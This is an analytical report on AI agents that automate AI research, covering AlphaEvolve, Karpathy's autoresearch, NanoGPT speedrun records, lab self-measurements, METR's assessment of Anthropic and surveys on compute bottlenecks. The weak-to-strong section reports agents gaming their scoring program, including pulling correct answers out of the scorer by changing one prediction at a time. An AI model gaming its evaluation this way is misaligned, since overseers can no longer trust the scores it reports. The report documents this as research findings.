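Cost is the easiest to rule out as the main cause of these failures. The Opus 4.8 agents spent less than half of their token budget and chose small datasets when they could have afforded larger ones. The H100 rerun is further evidence that cost was not the main cause. An agent can also succeed with expensive experiments when the goal is clear. Hugging Face gave an agent 11,000 H100-hours, worth about $27,500, to choose the training data for a 2-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The agent raised the average score from 58.8% to 62.8%, beating a mixture that people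 had developed using more than 200,000 H100-hours. The model, training code and evaluation were fixed, so the agent only had to choose the data.

The effect of length is harder to isolate, because every run in the Kirgis study lasted days. The forgotten instructions are a typical problem of long tasks, but the agents abandoned their best ideas within the first 5 to 14 hours, and the run with 14 restarts failed in much the same way as the one with 5. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has data on shorter tasks. In October 2026, the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The type of work made a larger difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models. Since monitoring tasks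 may also be shorter, these figures don't fully separate length from difficulty.

More time alone doesn't seem to be enough. Inc. Russia describes a Carnegie Mellon test in which nine AI systems worked without a time limit on 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the requirements set by the scientists who supplied the problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro worked for an average of 19.5 hours and did poorly, while GPT-6 Astra, which was also the judge, did best with a median of 1.3 hours. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show how extra time would affect either one.

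A lack of judgment best fits the reviewers' complaints, and it also fits comments from inside OpenAI, where computing power is much less scarce than in a university. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that some of the company's researchers think agents still lack "research taste" and produce work that people must check closely before scaling it up.

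"Judgment" is a broad term, however, and Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or became fixed on their first approach. In TasteVal, where the goal was clear, Opus 5.5 chose experiments better than the experts did, measured by the compute needed. The open-ended tests by Kirgis and Zhang used older models, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than the type of task. In InnovationEval, the agents had a clear measure of success but found only a small part of the possible gain, which suggests that such a measure isn't always enough.

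A more decisive test would give several agents the same unpublished question, model, budget and deadline. Some would work alone, and others would have an expert decide which hypotheses to pursue and when to abandon them. If only the agents with an expert produced acceptable papers, the others probably failed because of poor judgment. Researchers could then vary the number of GPU-hours and the deadline separately to see how much cost and time matter once the decisions are good.

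## What automated researchers have been used for so far

Developers have also used agents on problems from their own work. In the best-documented cases, a program scored each attempt in anywhere from seconds to a few hours. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the benchmark studies because the people who ran the agents usually reported the results themselves and rarely said how many other projects had failed.

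### Kernels and data centres at Google

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to rewrite a program repeatedly. A second program runs and scores every version, and the models use the best ones as starting points for further changes. A person has to write the scoring program first but doesn't have to judge the versions between rounds.

Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel cuts large multiplications into pieces that fit in the chip's fast memory, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the pieces. Google DeepMind collected the sizes of real multiplications, used half of them in the search and kept the other half for the final test. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, these figures imply that the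 kernel had taken up about 5% of the training time.

Even a 1% saving on a training run as large as Grok 4's would be worth about $9 million at the earlier prices, as much as a near-frontier experiment costs. Google DeepMind didn't publish the cost of its tests, but timing a kernel usually costs less than a cent.

AlphaEvolve also improved the scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are free, no new job can use those processors. AlphaEvolve wrote short formulas that rate how well each job fits each machine, and a simulator tested them on records of past workloads. The best one recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and Google DeepMind says measurements after deployment matched the simulation. Both results transferred to production, though only Google DeepMind has reported on them.

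Google DeepMind reported that, on a separate set of more than 50 mathematics problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. There is no similar count for engineering problems, so the kernel and the scheduler could be two successes out of five attempts or out of a hundred.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program that lets a coding agent run training experiments unattended. The agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for a few minutes, and keeps the edit if the loss on validation data falls. Karpathy ran it for about two days on nanochat, his project for cheaply training a model about as good as GPT-2. The agent made about 700 runs and found about 20 improvements.

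The agent averaged one run every four minutes. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, each run cost about 17 cents if the agent used one chip and $1.37 if it used eight.

Karpathy tested the 20 successful changes, out of 700 tried, on a model with twice as many layers and reported that they carried over. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%, which is about 0.6% per change. Without this test, the 20 successes would be weak evidence, since a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 35 by chance. Twenty false positives would probably not have sped up the larger model at all. But the larger model is still very small and costs less than $40 to train on eight H100s, so the test provides little evidence about frontier models.

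The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* describes an overnight run in which an agent found fine adjustments that Karpathy had missed in months of tuning by hand. Some of the adjustments affected one another, which makes them hard for a person to find one at a time. Researchers often skip careful tuning when they compare methods on small models, so agents that do it cheaply could make those comparisons more reliable even if they never produce an original idea. Karpathy expects less of agents where results are harder to measure, saying that "anything that feels softer is, like, worse."

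### Four records in the NanoGPT speedrun

Autoresearch was one person's project, but the NanoGPT speedrun has a public history of improvements by many people and a few agents. In April 2026, METR classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, with help from Claude Code. It rated each one by how difficult the idea was to find:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Adopting a library or changing settings | Upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch |
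| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Increasing the batch size in three stages |
| Deep | A novel idea, or an unexpected use of one from elsewhere | Adding information about pairs of tokens to every layer |
| Breakthrough | New research that others widely adopt | The Muon optimizer |

Four records, all from late 2025 or early 2026, credit an AI agent together with a person. One agent improved the way training is divided among chips, and another merged several steps of the loss calculation into one kernel. A third made a kernel use memory more efficiently. The fourth, Station, changed the learning-rate schedule and started training on shorter texts. Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months. All four contributions used or adapted existing ideas, and METR rated them shallow or moderate.

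Most human records are also shallow or moderate. If 80% of recent ones were, four picked at random would all be shallow or moderate 41% of the time. That probability would fall below 5% only with at least 14 agent records, all shallow or moderate. METR judged that the four agent records did not differ much from a random sample of recent human ones. Nobody outside the teams knows how much people directed the agents, how many attempts failed first or how much computing they used. A single attempt at the speedrun costs about 50 cents, but the total cost of finding each record is therefore unknown to outsiders.

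Shallow ideas can also be valuable. Training became 31 times as fast over the whole period, and shallow and moderate ideas accounted for a factor of about 21. Switching to a newly released library for one part of the model made training 30% faster. But people had already used up many of the easy options by the time agents arrived. Only one of the first 20 records introduced an original idea, compared with a third of the later ones. An agent that mainly applies known techniques might therefore have looked much better in 2024.

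The speedrun's history doesn't show whether the agents' changes help other models. Some of the changes, such as the faster kernels, would presumably be useful to anyone with similar code.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

The most impressive published result comes from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. People may one day have to supervise models that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on the answers of a weaker one, which are often wrong. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to a team of agents and measured success with this score:

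score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The "best accuracy" is what the strong model, or student, would achieve if it learned from correct answers. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the best accuracy were 80%, a score of 0.23 would mean that the student was right 64.6% of the time, and a score of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

In the main experiment, the models had to judge which of two chat replies was better. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The researchers chose small models partly because each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a best score of 0.23. Nine agents using Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour, including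 computing and the model's tokens. A test that took an agent two hours therefore cost about $44.

The agents had advantages over the people. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could combine methods and invent new ones. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents also had about seven times as many hours. And the agents could send predictions to the scoring program as often as they liked, so the test data served as validation data and the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

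The agents also exploited the scoring in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On math problems, where the models had to judge whether an answer was right, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct. On programming problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, which made the teacher and the student unnecessary. Some agents trained with many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring program by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. A limit on submissions stopped this only when it was as low as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. The researchers used the chat data for the main search because it was harder to exploit.

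Wen and colleagues tested whether two of the discovered methods also worked on the mathematics and programming data, changing only the methods' settings. The best method worked on both, and the other worked on mathematics but failed on programming.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the methods from the agents' $18,000 search on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had scored 0.78 in the small experiment, but in production it improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect, perhaps rightly, that they got too little information out of the larger model because they tried only one simple way of eliciting its preferences.

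Besides supplying the problem and the score, people gave each agent a different general direction to start from, which made the search faster and the final score higher. Agents that chose their own directions soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own answers. The use of small models also affected which ideas succeeded. Methods that used reinforcement learning or put examples in the prompt mostly failed, although they might work on more capable models.

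### How the laboratories measure themselves

Companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research overall. In one recurring test, Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code run at about 3 times its original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run at about 52 times its original speed in April 2026. The figures are unaudited, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

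The task stayed the same, so the rise is good evidence that the models have become better at it. It doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times as fast. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, presumably because engineers had already spent years on that code.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

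The R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in September 2026, estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", with people supervising. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so an error in how they rate AI work would affect the whole index. The index also doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up research. If the 26% took no time and everything else went at its old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because the tasks it leads may be less important.

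OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and decide what to study. By OpenAI's figures, more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to step in.

None of these measures says how much faster the models themselves are improving.

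### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, followed eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

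METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that most, but not all, of the METR team held this view.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The gap between 1.4 and 1.9 could mean that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or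 that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 shortly before METR's estimate, which is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the overall rate is instead 1.3 times the old rate, AI makes progress about 1.2 times as fast, and if it is 3 times the old rate, about 2.1 times as fast. The 80% is also a subjective judgment,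 so the real range is wider.

Staff gave much higher figures for their own work, saying in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR gave these answers very little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions. Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the company's overall progress could have sped up much less. By Amdahl's law, making 44% of a process 12 times as fast makes the whole process only about 1.7 times as fast.

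Brinsa reports that a researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. AI has reduced the labour cost of these experiments but not the price of the chips. Another employee at the same company thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

AI still mostly assists researchers. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw signs that this might change soon. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes METR as saying it had seen no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next twelve months, including in experiment compute. METR has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned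 more.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of improvement in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had seen separate data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, but the public version has no figures for individual stages of training. As a result, readers can't tell whether AI has sped up expensive pretraining research as much as cheaper kinds of work.

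Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended removing the evidence by arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This is plausible, but Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, and nobody outside the company can check whether the removed evidence supports the conclusion. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

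In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga (2026) reported. In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The public wording was accurate, but most readers would have imagined a smaller number, which shows how much can depend on what a company chooses to publish.

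### Cheap scores and missing failures

| Case | Cost of one test | Gain | Transfer | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, kernel | Probably under 1 cent | Kernel 23% faster, training time down 1% | In production | Google DeepMind |
| AlphaEvolve, scheduling | Unpublished | 0.7% of computing capacity | In production | Google DeepMind |
| Autoresearch | $0.17–1.37 | Training time down 11% | To a model with twice as many layers | Karpathy |
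| Four speedrun records | About $0.50 | Four new records | Unknown | Public record, METR |
| Weak-to-strong agents | About $44 | 0.97 against 0.23 | To one or two other datasets, but no measurable gain in production | Anthropic |

The published successes of automated researchers are mostly in work that can be scored automatically and at low cost. The acceleration that METR measured is also in benchmark results, and benchmarks are designed to cover tasks that are easy to check.

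Selective reporting could produce much of this pattern. Suppose 200 teams try agents on kernels, 20 try them on large pretraining experiments because those cost more, and one project in ten succeeds in both areas. The public would hear of 20 successes with kernels and 2 with pretraining, even though the agents were equally good at both. If companies also kept half of their pretraining results secret, the public would hear of only 1 pretraining success. Successes are also easier to recognise and announce when they can be expressed as a number.

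In studies that count every attempt, agents have also generally done better on work with a clear score than on open-ended questions, so the difference is probably real, though the list of successes may exaggerate it. Selective reporting is more likely to have distorted the size of the gains and the apparent success rate.

It is less clear how much cost matters, because Hugging Face's agent chose training data successfully even though its experiments were expensive. But cheaper experiments allow many more attempts, which helps agents that fail most of the time. Autoresearch needed about 35 runs for each improvement. That is about $6 per improvement at 17 cents a run, but it would be more than $7,000 at $210 a run, the cost of a small pretraining experiment.

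Companies could quite easily publish the failures they now leave out. Wen and colleagues point out that their agents automatically record every idea that didn't work, which human researchers seldom write up.

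## What AI researchers say limits their experiments

AI companies don't publish how long their researchers wait for chips or how much of each project they spend writing code, so what outsiders know comes mostly from interviews and small surveys. Respondents often name computing power as a limit, but they disagree about how far choosing better experiments could make up for a shortage.

### Nine hundred times the labour

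Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers described a hypothetical company that replaces each employee with 30 AI copies. Each copy has that employee's skills but thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much research labour. Its compute for experiments and training keeps growing at the usual rate, and the copies run on additional chips.

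The researchers estimated how much faster one of their own past projects would have gone, and how quickly the field would make several years' worth of normal progress. They also estimated how much particular improvements would speed up the experimental part of a project or, in the last column, the whole project. The table gives their answers as speed-up factors.

| Researcher | Own project | AI progress overall | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of chips and staff |
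|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5–3 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 | 1.5–2 | Less than from no bugs | More than from no bugs | About as much as from no bugs |
| 3 | 8–11, possibly far more | 20 | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 | 10–100 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5–10 | 2–5 | 2–5 | "Massively" faster | Little effect |
| 5 | No estimate | 3–10 | 1.05 | 1.1–1.15 | 1.15–1.2 | 1.05 |

Forethought summarises the overall estimates as 2 to 20 times faster, although the lowest was 1.5. Even 20 is far below 900, and most of the researchers said the main reason was the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute in 2024.

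The interviewees disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. Researcher 4 expected the next three years' worth of progress to come 10 times as fast, but ten years' worth to come only about 3 times as fast. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow over longer periods. One interviewee thought companies would soon use up the easy improvements and then need more compute to find others. Another expected a discovery as important as the transformer within 3 to 10 years, and thought abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading to it.

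The separate estimates are not very consistent with each other. Researcher 3's four factors multiply to at least 400, but they expected overall progress to be only 20 times as fast. For the whole group, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) reports a geometric mean of about 5 for the direct estimates and 14 for the combined factors. It attributes the difference to great uncertainty and the short time people had to think. The factors also overlap, since a better-designed experiment probably has fewer bugs.

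### Code for small experiments, chips for large ones

The interviewees expected faster programming to help small experiments most, because writing the code for one often takes longer than running the experiment. Suppose two experiments each take 8 hours to program, and one then runs for an hour and the other for two weeks. If programming becomes 30 times as fast, the small experiment takes about 1.3 hours instead of 9, which is 7 times as fast, while the large one finishes only 2% sooner. Large experiments also gain less from better debugging, because researchers usually fix most bugs in smaller runs first.

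A company with unlimited programmers and too few chips would want to replace large experiments with many small ones. One interviewee warned that some methods don't work without enough compute, such as generative adversarial networks, which train a model that generates data, such as images, against another that distinguishes it from real data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. The interviewee suggested running experiments at the smallest scale that is still informative. The pretraining studies suggest that this scale is easier to choose for a change to one component than for a new architecture.

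Researcher 2 thought changes to numerical precision, architecture, data and optimizers could each bring a twofold speed-up. If these gains multiplied, the total speed-up would be 16-fold, but gains from separate changes to a model have overlapped heavily in past experiments. One interviewee pointed out that finding such changes also takes compute.

Scaffolding and fine-tuning looked more promising for a company short of chips. One interviewee expected abundant labour to produce much better prompts and scaffolds, and considered fine-tuning more "talent-limited than compute-limited". That view was reasonable in March 2024 and still applies to small fine-tuning runs. It applies less well to reinforcement learning, where a first test of one design choice can now take about 4,000 GPU-hours.

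Another proposal was to have the copies write training data. Many copies working together might produce better answers than any one of them, and the company could train its next model on those answers. Producing so much text would take a lot of compute, but the scenario included the chips needed to run the copies.

### Programming time and the agents' own compute

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers for Epoch AI. Three worked or had recently worked at large industry laboratories, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on coding and debugging rather than forming hypotheses or interpreting results.

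Coding and debugging took up much of the eight researchers' time. One had spent at least a month programming different versions of sparse attention, in which a model relates each token to only some of the others. Another estimated that debugging took about 70% of coding time. Choosing a hypothesis took much less time, but most of the researchers considered it extremely important because a poor choice can waste the whole project.

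The researchers disagreed about how much an agent that could carry out well-defined experiments would speed up research. Five expected a significant effect, and one of them said the agent would automate 60% of their work. By Amdahl's law, that would make the researcher at most 2.5 times as productive. The other three expected little effect. One thought the agent would save "hours or days in a multi-month project" and argued that researchers need to write unfamiliar code themselves to understand what might go wrong later.

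Two of the eight researchers predicted that within five years agents would program and run experiments from plain-language descriptions. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest help. The most optimistic predictions about coding now look the most accurate, given the share of short research tasks that OpenAI's agents already complete. The pessimists also claimed that better coding would do little for research as a whole, which is harder to check.

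Three of Owen's interviewees raised compute as an obstacle, but they were worried about the chips needed to run the agents themselves. If automated research took a lot of compute, a laboratory might prefer to use that compute for experiments and larger models. This problem did not arise in the Forethought scenario because the copies had their own chips.

People's answers also depended on the kind of research they did. Those who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, while those who worked on large ones described it as a significant challenge. One of the latter kept a big spreadsheet of when each planned experiment was due to run.

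### Better researchers with the same chips

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before seeing the replies.

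The median answer for the choice of experiments alone was 3.25 times. If the effects multiply, everything else accounts for a factor of about 1.9. These answers imply that a company could get much more out of the same chips by choosing better experiments.

Two of Forethought's five interviewees estimated that better-designed experiments would bring a gain of only 10–15%. One interviewee said that a nearly optimal choice of experiments "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do", and another thought that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose them. A third suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, in which case choosing more of those would help a lot.

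This disagreement may come partly from asking different questions. Forethought asked about giving the same people far more time to think, while Kokotajlo and Lifland asked about replacing average researchers with the best ones. More time may not give an average researcher the judgment of an excellent one. The experts' large lead over the early reasoning model o1 in TasteVal supports the idea that good choices save compute, although that lead was probably much larger than the gap between colleagues at one company.

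*Takeoff Forecast* also gives two informal polls about compute:

| Respondents | With 10 times the compute | With a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 185 people on Twitter | Median between 1.2 and 2 times as fast | Not reported |
| 6 AI safety researchers | Median 1.18 times as fast | Median 0.6 times as fast |

If a shortage of chips had been the main limit on experiments, ten times as many chips should have made a much larger difference. But safety research often needs less compute than building frontier models, and Kokotajlo and Lifland suspected that the Twitter respondents needed less too. They therefore guessed that frontier researchers with a tenth of their compute would work at 0.4 times their usual speed. A poll of people who train the largest models could give quite a different figure.

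### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

In August 2025, METR published *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a survey it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 8 experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events, how likely AI was to improve as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

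The unit was effective compute, which combines growth in hardware with improvements in software. If a model uses twice the compute of an earlier one and its methods are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold.

| Condition | Experts' median probability | Superforecasters' median probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

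The condition more than doubled the superforecasters' estimate but hardly changed the experts'. Both groups still thought a threefold acceleration was unlikely, even if agents could outdo people at a month of research. Limited compute could explain this, but so could the 2029 deadline, which left little time for two years of rapid progress. The experts thought the acceleration was more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

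Both groups thought post-training was the most likely area to speed up, and neither expected the growth of physical compute to accelerate significantly. The expectation about post-training matches the Forethought interviewee's view of fine-tuning, although METR's respondents did not necessarily run such experiments. METR chose the experts for their experience in technical research or in forecasting AI, and says they don't represent the field. It also warns that some medians are fragile because individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

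### Answers since agents began writing code

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, when coding agents were already in use. Eleven of them worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. Compute came up as a limit on automated AI research in 11 interviews, and data in 5. Some researchers thought engineering could overcome the compute limit, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

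Fifteen researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought that AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. That would increase the demand for chips, because a laboratory that can't judge ideas in advance has to test more of them.

Research also competes with customers for chips. In 10 interviews, limited compute came up as a reason for companies to keep their best research models to themselves. One former employee of a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of compute might do as much research as $1 million in salaries. That would give a company good reason to move chips from customers to automated researchers, but it also needs revenue to pay for the chips.

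No survey published in 2026 appears to have asked staff at AI labs how long they wait for compute. The closest evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which one researcher described trying far more ideas now that coding them takes less time. Forethought's interviewees had predicted this effect for small experiments.

Trying more ideas should also make researchers wait longer for chips, but METR tentatively reported no sign of a serious shortage ahead. Perhaps most of the additional experiments are small, or Anthropic's supply of chips is growing fast enough to keep up. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

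### How much the answers can support

Five people are too few to establish a typical view. If Forethought had picked its five interviewees at random, there would be a 94% chance that the median view of all such researchers lay between the lowest and highest answers, which were roughly 1.5 and 20. If Owen's eight had been a random sample, the three who raised compute would be consistent with anywhere from 9% to 76% of researchers sharing that concern.

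None of the studies chose people at random. Forethought found its interviewees through professional networks, and thinks they best represent people who expect fairly rapid progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed, including 10 found through contacts and recommendations. People in these circles often discuss the same arguments, so agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

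Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers have seen more of the recent progress first-hand, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join such companies. Hopes can also influence answers. One of Forethought's interviewees was glad that others saw compute as a bottleneck, because the idea of a software-only singularity "just sounds terrifying".

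The respondents' answers about their own work are probably the most reliable. Researchers know whether they were waiting for code or for chips on their last project, and the distinction between small and large experiments fits the published costs and running times. The estimates for a company with 900 times its present labour are guesses, because nobody has worked at one.

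## Which research directions scarce compute favours

A laboratory without enough compute to test all its ideas has to choose between many small experiments and a few large ones. Small experiments are often the better choice. But people and agents may also prefer them simply because they produce results easily, leaving more valuable work undone.

### A rule for ranking experiments

One way to rank ideas is to divide the gain that each one promises by the cost of testing it:

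priority = (p × v × q) ÷ (c + w × d)

In this rule, p is the chance that the idea shows a gain in its test, and v is the size of that gain. The test's reliability, q, is the share of the measured gain that will hold up in the model that matters. The test uses c GPU-hours of compute and takes d days to give a result, and w is the number of GPU-hours treated as equivalent to one day's delay.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scaffolding idea takes 50 GPU-hours to test and has a 10% chance of a 1% gain. A pretraining idea takes 50,000 GPU-hours and has a 5% chance of a 20% gain. Ignoring reliability and delay, the expected gain is 0.1% for the scaffolding idea and 1% for the pretraining idea. The scaffolding idea has a tenth of the expected gain but uses a thousandth of the compute, so its expected gain per GPU-hour is 100 times as high.

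Counting delay reduces this advantage. If a day of waiting is treated as equal to 100 GPU-hours, and the scaffolding test takes one day while the other takes two weeks, the totals are 150 and 51,400 GPU-hours. The scaffolding idea is then only 34 times better, because its test uses a thousandth of the compute but takes a fourteenth of the time. The right value for a day of waiting depends on what other work needs the result. It is close to zero if researchers can get on with something else, and high if the next ten experiments depend on the answer.

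### Why cheap labour makes compute matter more

The example so far leaves out labour, which can be most of the cost of a small experiment. Suppose the scaffolding idea takes 20 hours of skilled work and the pretraining idea takes 40, at the $150 an hour that METR assumed in its speedrun study. A GPU-hour still costs $2.50.

| | Scaffolding idea | Pretraining idea |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | $125 | $125,000 |
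| Human labour | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Cost per expected 1% gain, with human labour | $31,250 | $131,000 |
| Cost per expected 1% gain, with labour at a hundredth of the price | $1,550 | $125,060 |

With human labour, the scaffolding idea is only about 4 times better value than the other idea. If AI does the same work for a hundredth of the price, the scaffolding idea becomes about 81 times better value, because labour is nearly all of the cost of a small experiment but very little of the cost of a large one.

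The make-up of costs changes in a similar way in the NanoGPT speedrun. For the two contributors METR interviewed, labour cost about $3,600 per record and chips roughly $240 to $320, less than a tenth of the total. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." For most of METR's agents, by contrast, experiments were the main cost.

Plentiful labour also makes each GPU-hour more valuable to a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips, even if the rental price of a chip stays the same. Suppose the laboratory can run 200 small tests. If its researchers have 200 ideas, it can test them all, including the worst. If agents supply 20,000 ideas, each test uses chips that could have tested another idea, possibly a good one. A large experiment is then worth running only if it is likely to be more useful than the small tests its chips could have run instead.

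Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) predicts that laboratories will respond to scarce compute by moving to the research that makes the best use of abundant cognitive labour, which might include scaffolding, smaller experiments and AI-generated training data. It argues that only one of these routes has to yield enough progress, so a laboratory could neglect compute-heavy research without much harm. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it depends on how long the routes that need little compute keep producing gains.

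### When cheap ideas run out

The scaffolding idea stays ahead until its yield falls a hundredfold. That could happen quickly. Suppose the expected gain halves after every 100 ideas tested, because researchers try the best ones first:

| Scaffolding ideas already tested | Expected gain from the next idea | Value per GPU-hour relative to the pretraining idea |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 50 |
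| 300 | 0.0125% | 12.5 |
| 500 | 0.003% | 3.1 |
| 700 | 0.0008% | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1 |

Once the laboratory has tested 700 low-compute ideas, the pretraining idea is the better choice. By then it has used 35,000 GPU-hours, less than the pretraining test would have taken, and has gained about 20% in total if the gains add up. On 150 chips this would take about ten days. A team of people might need years to test that many ideas, so starting with low-compute experiments could serve them well for a whole career, whereas a team of agents could reach the point where pretraining is the better choice within two weeks.

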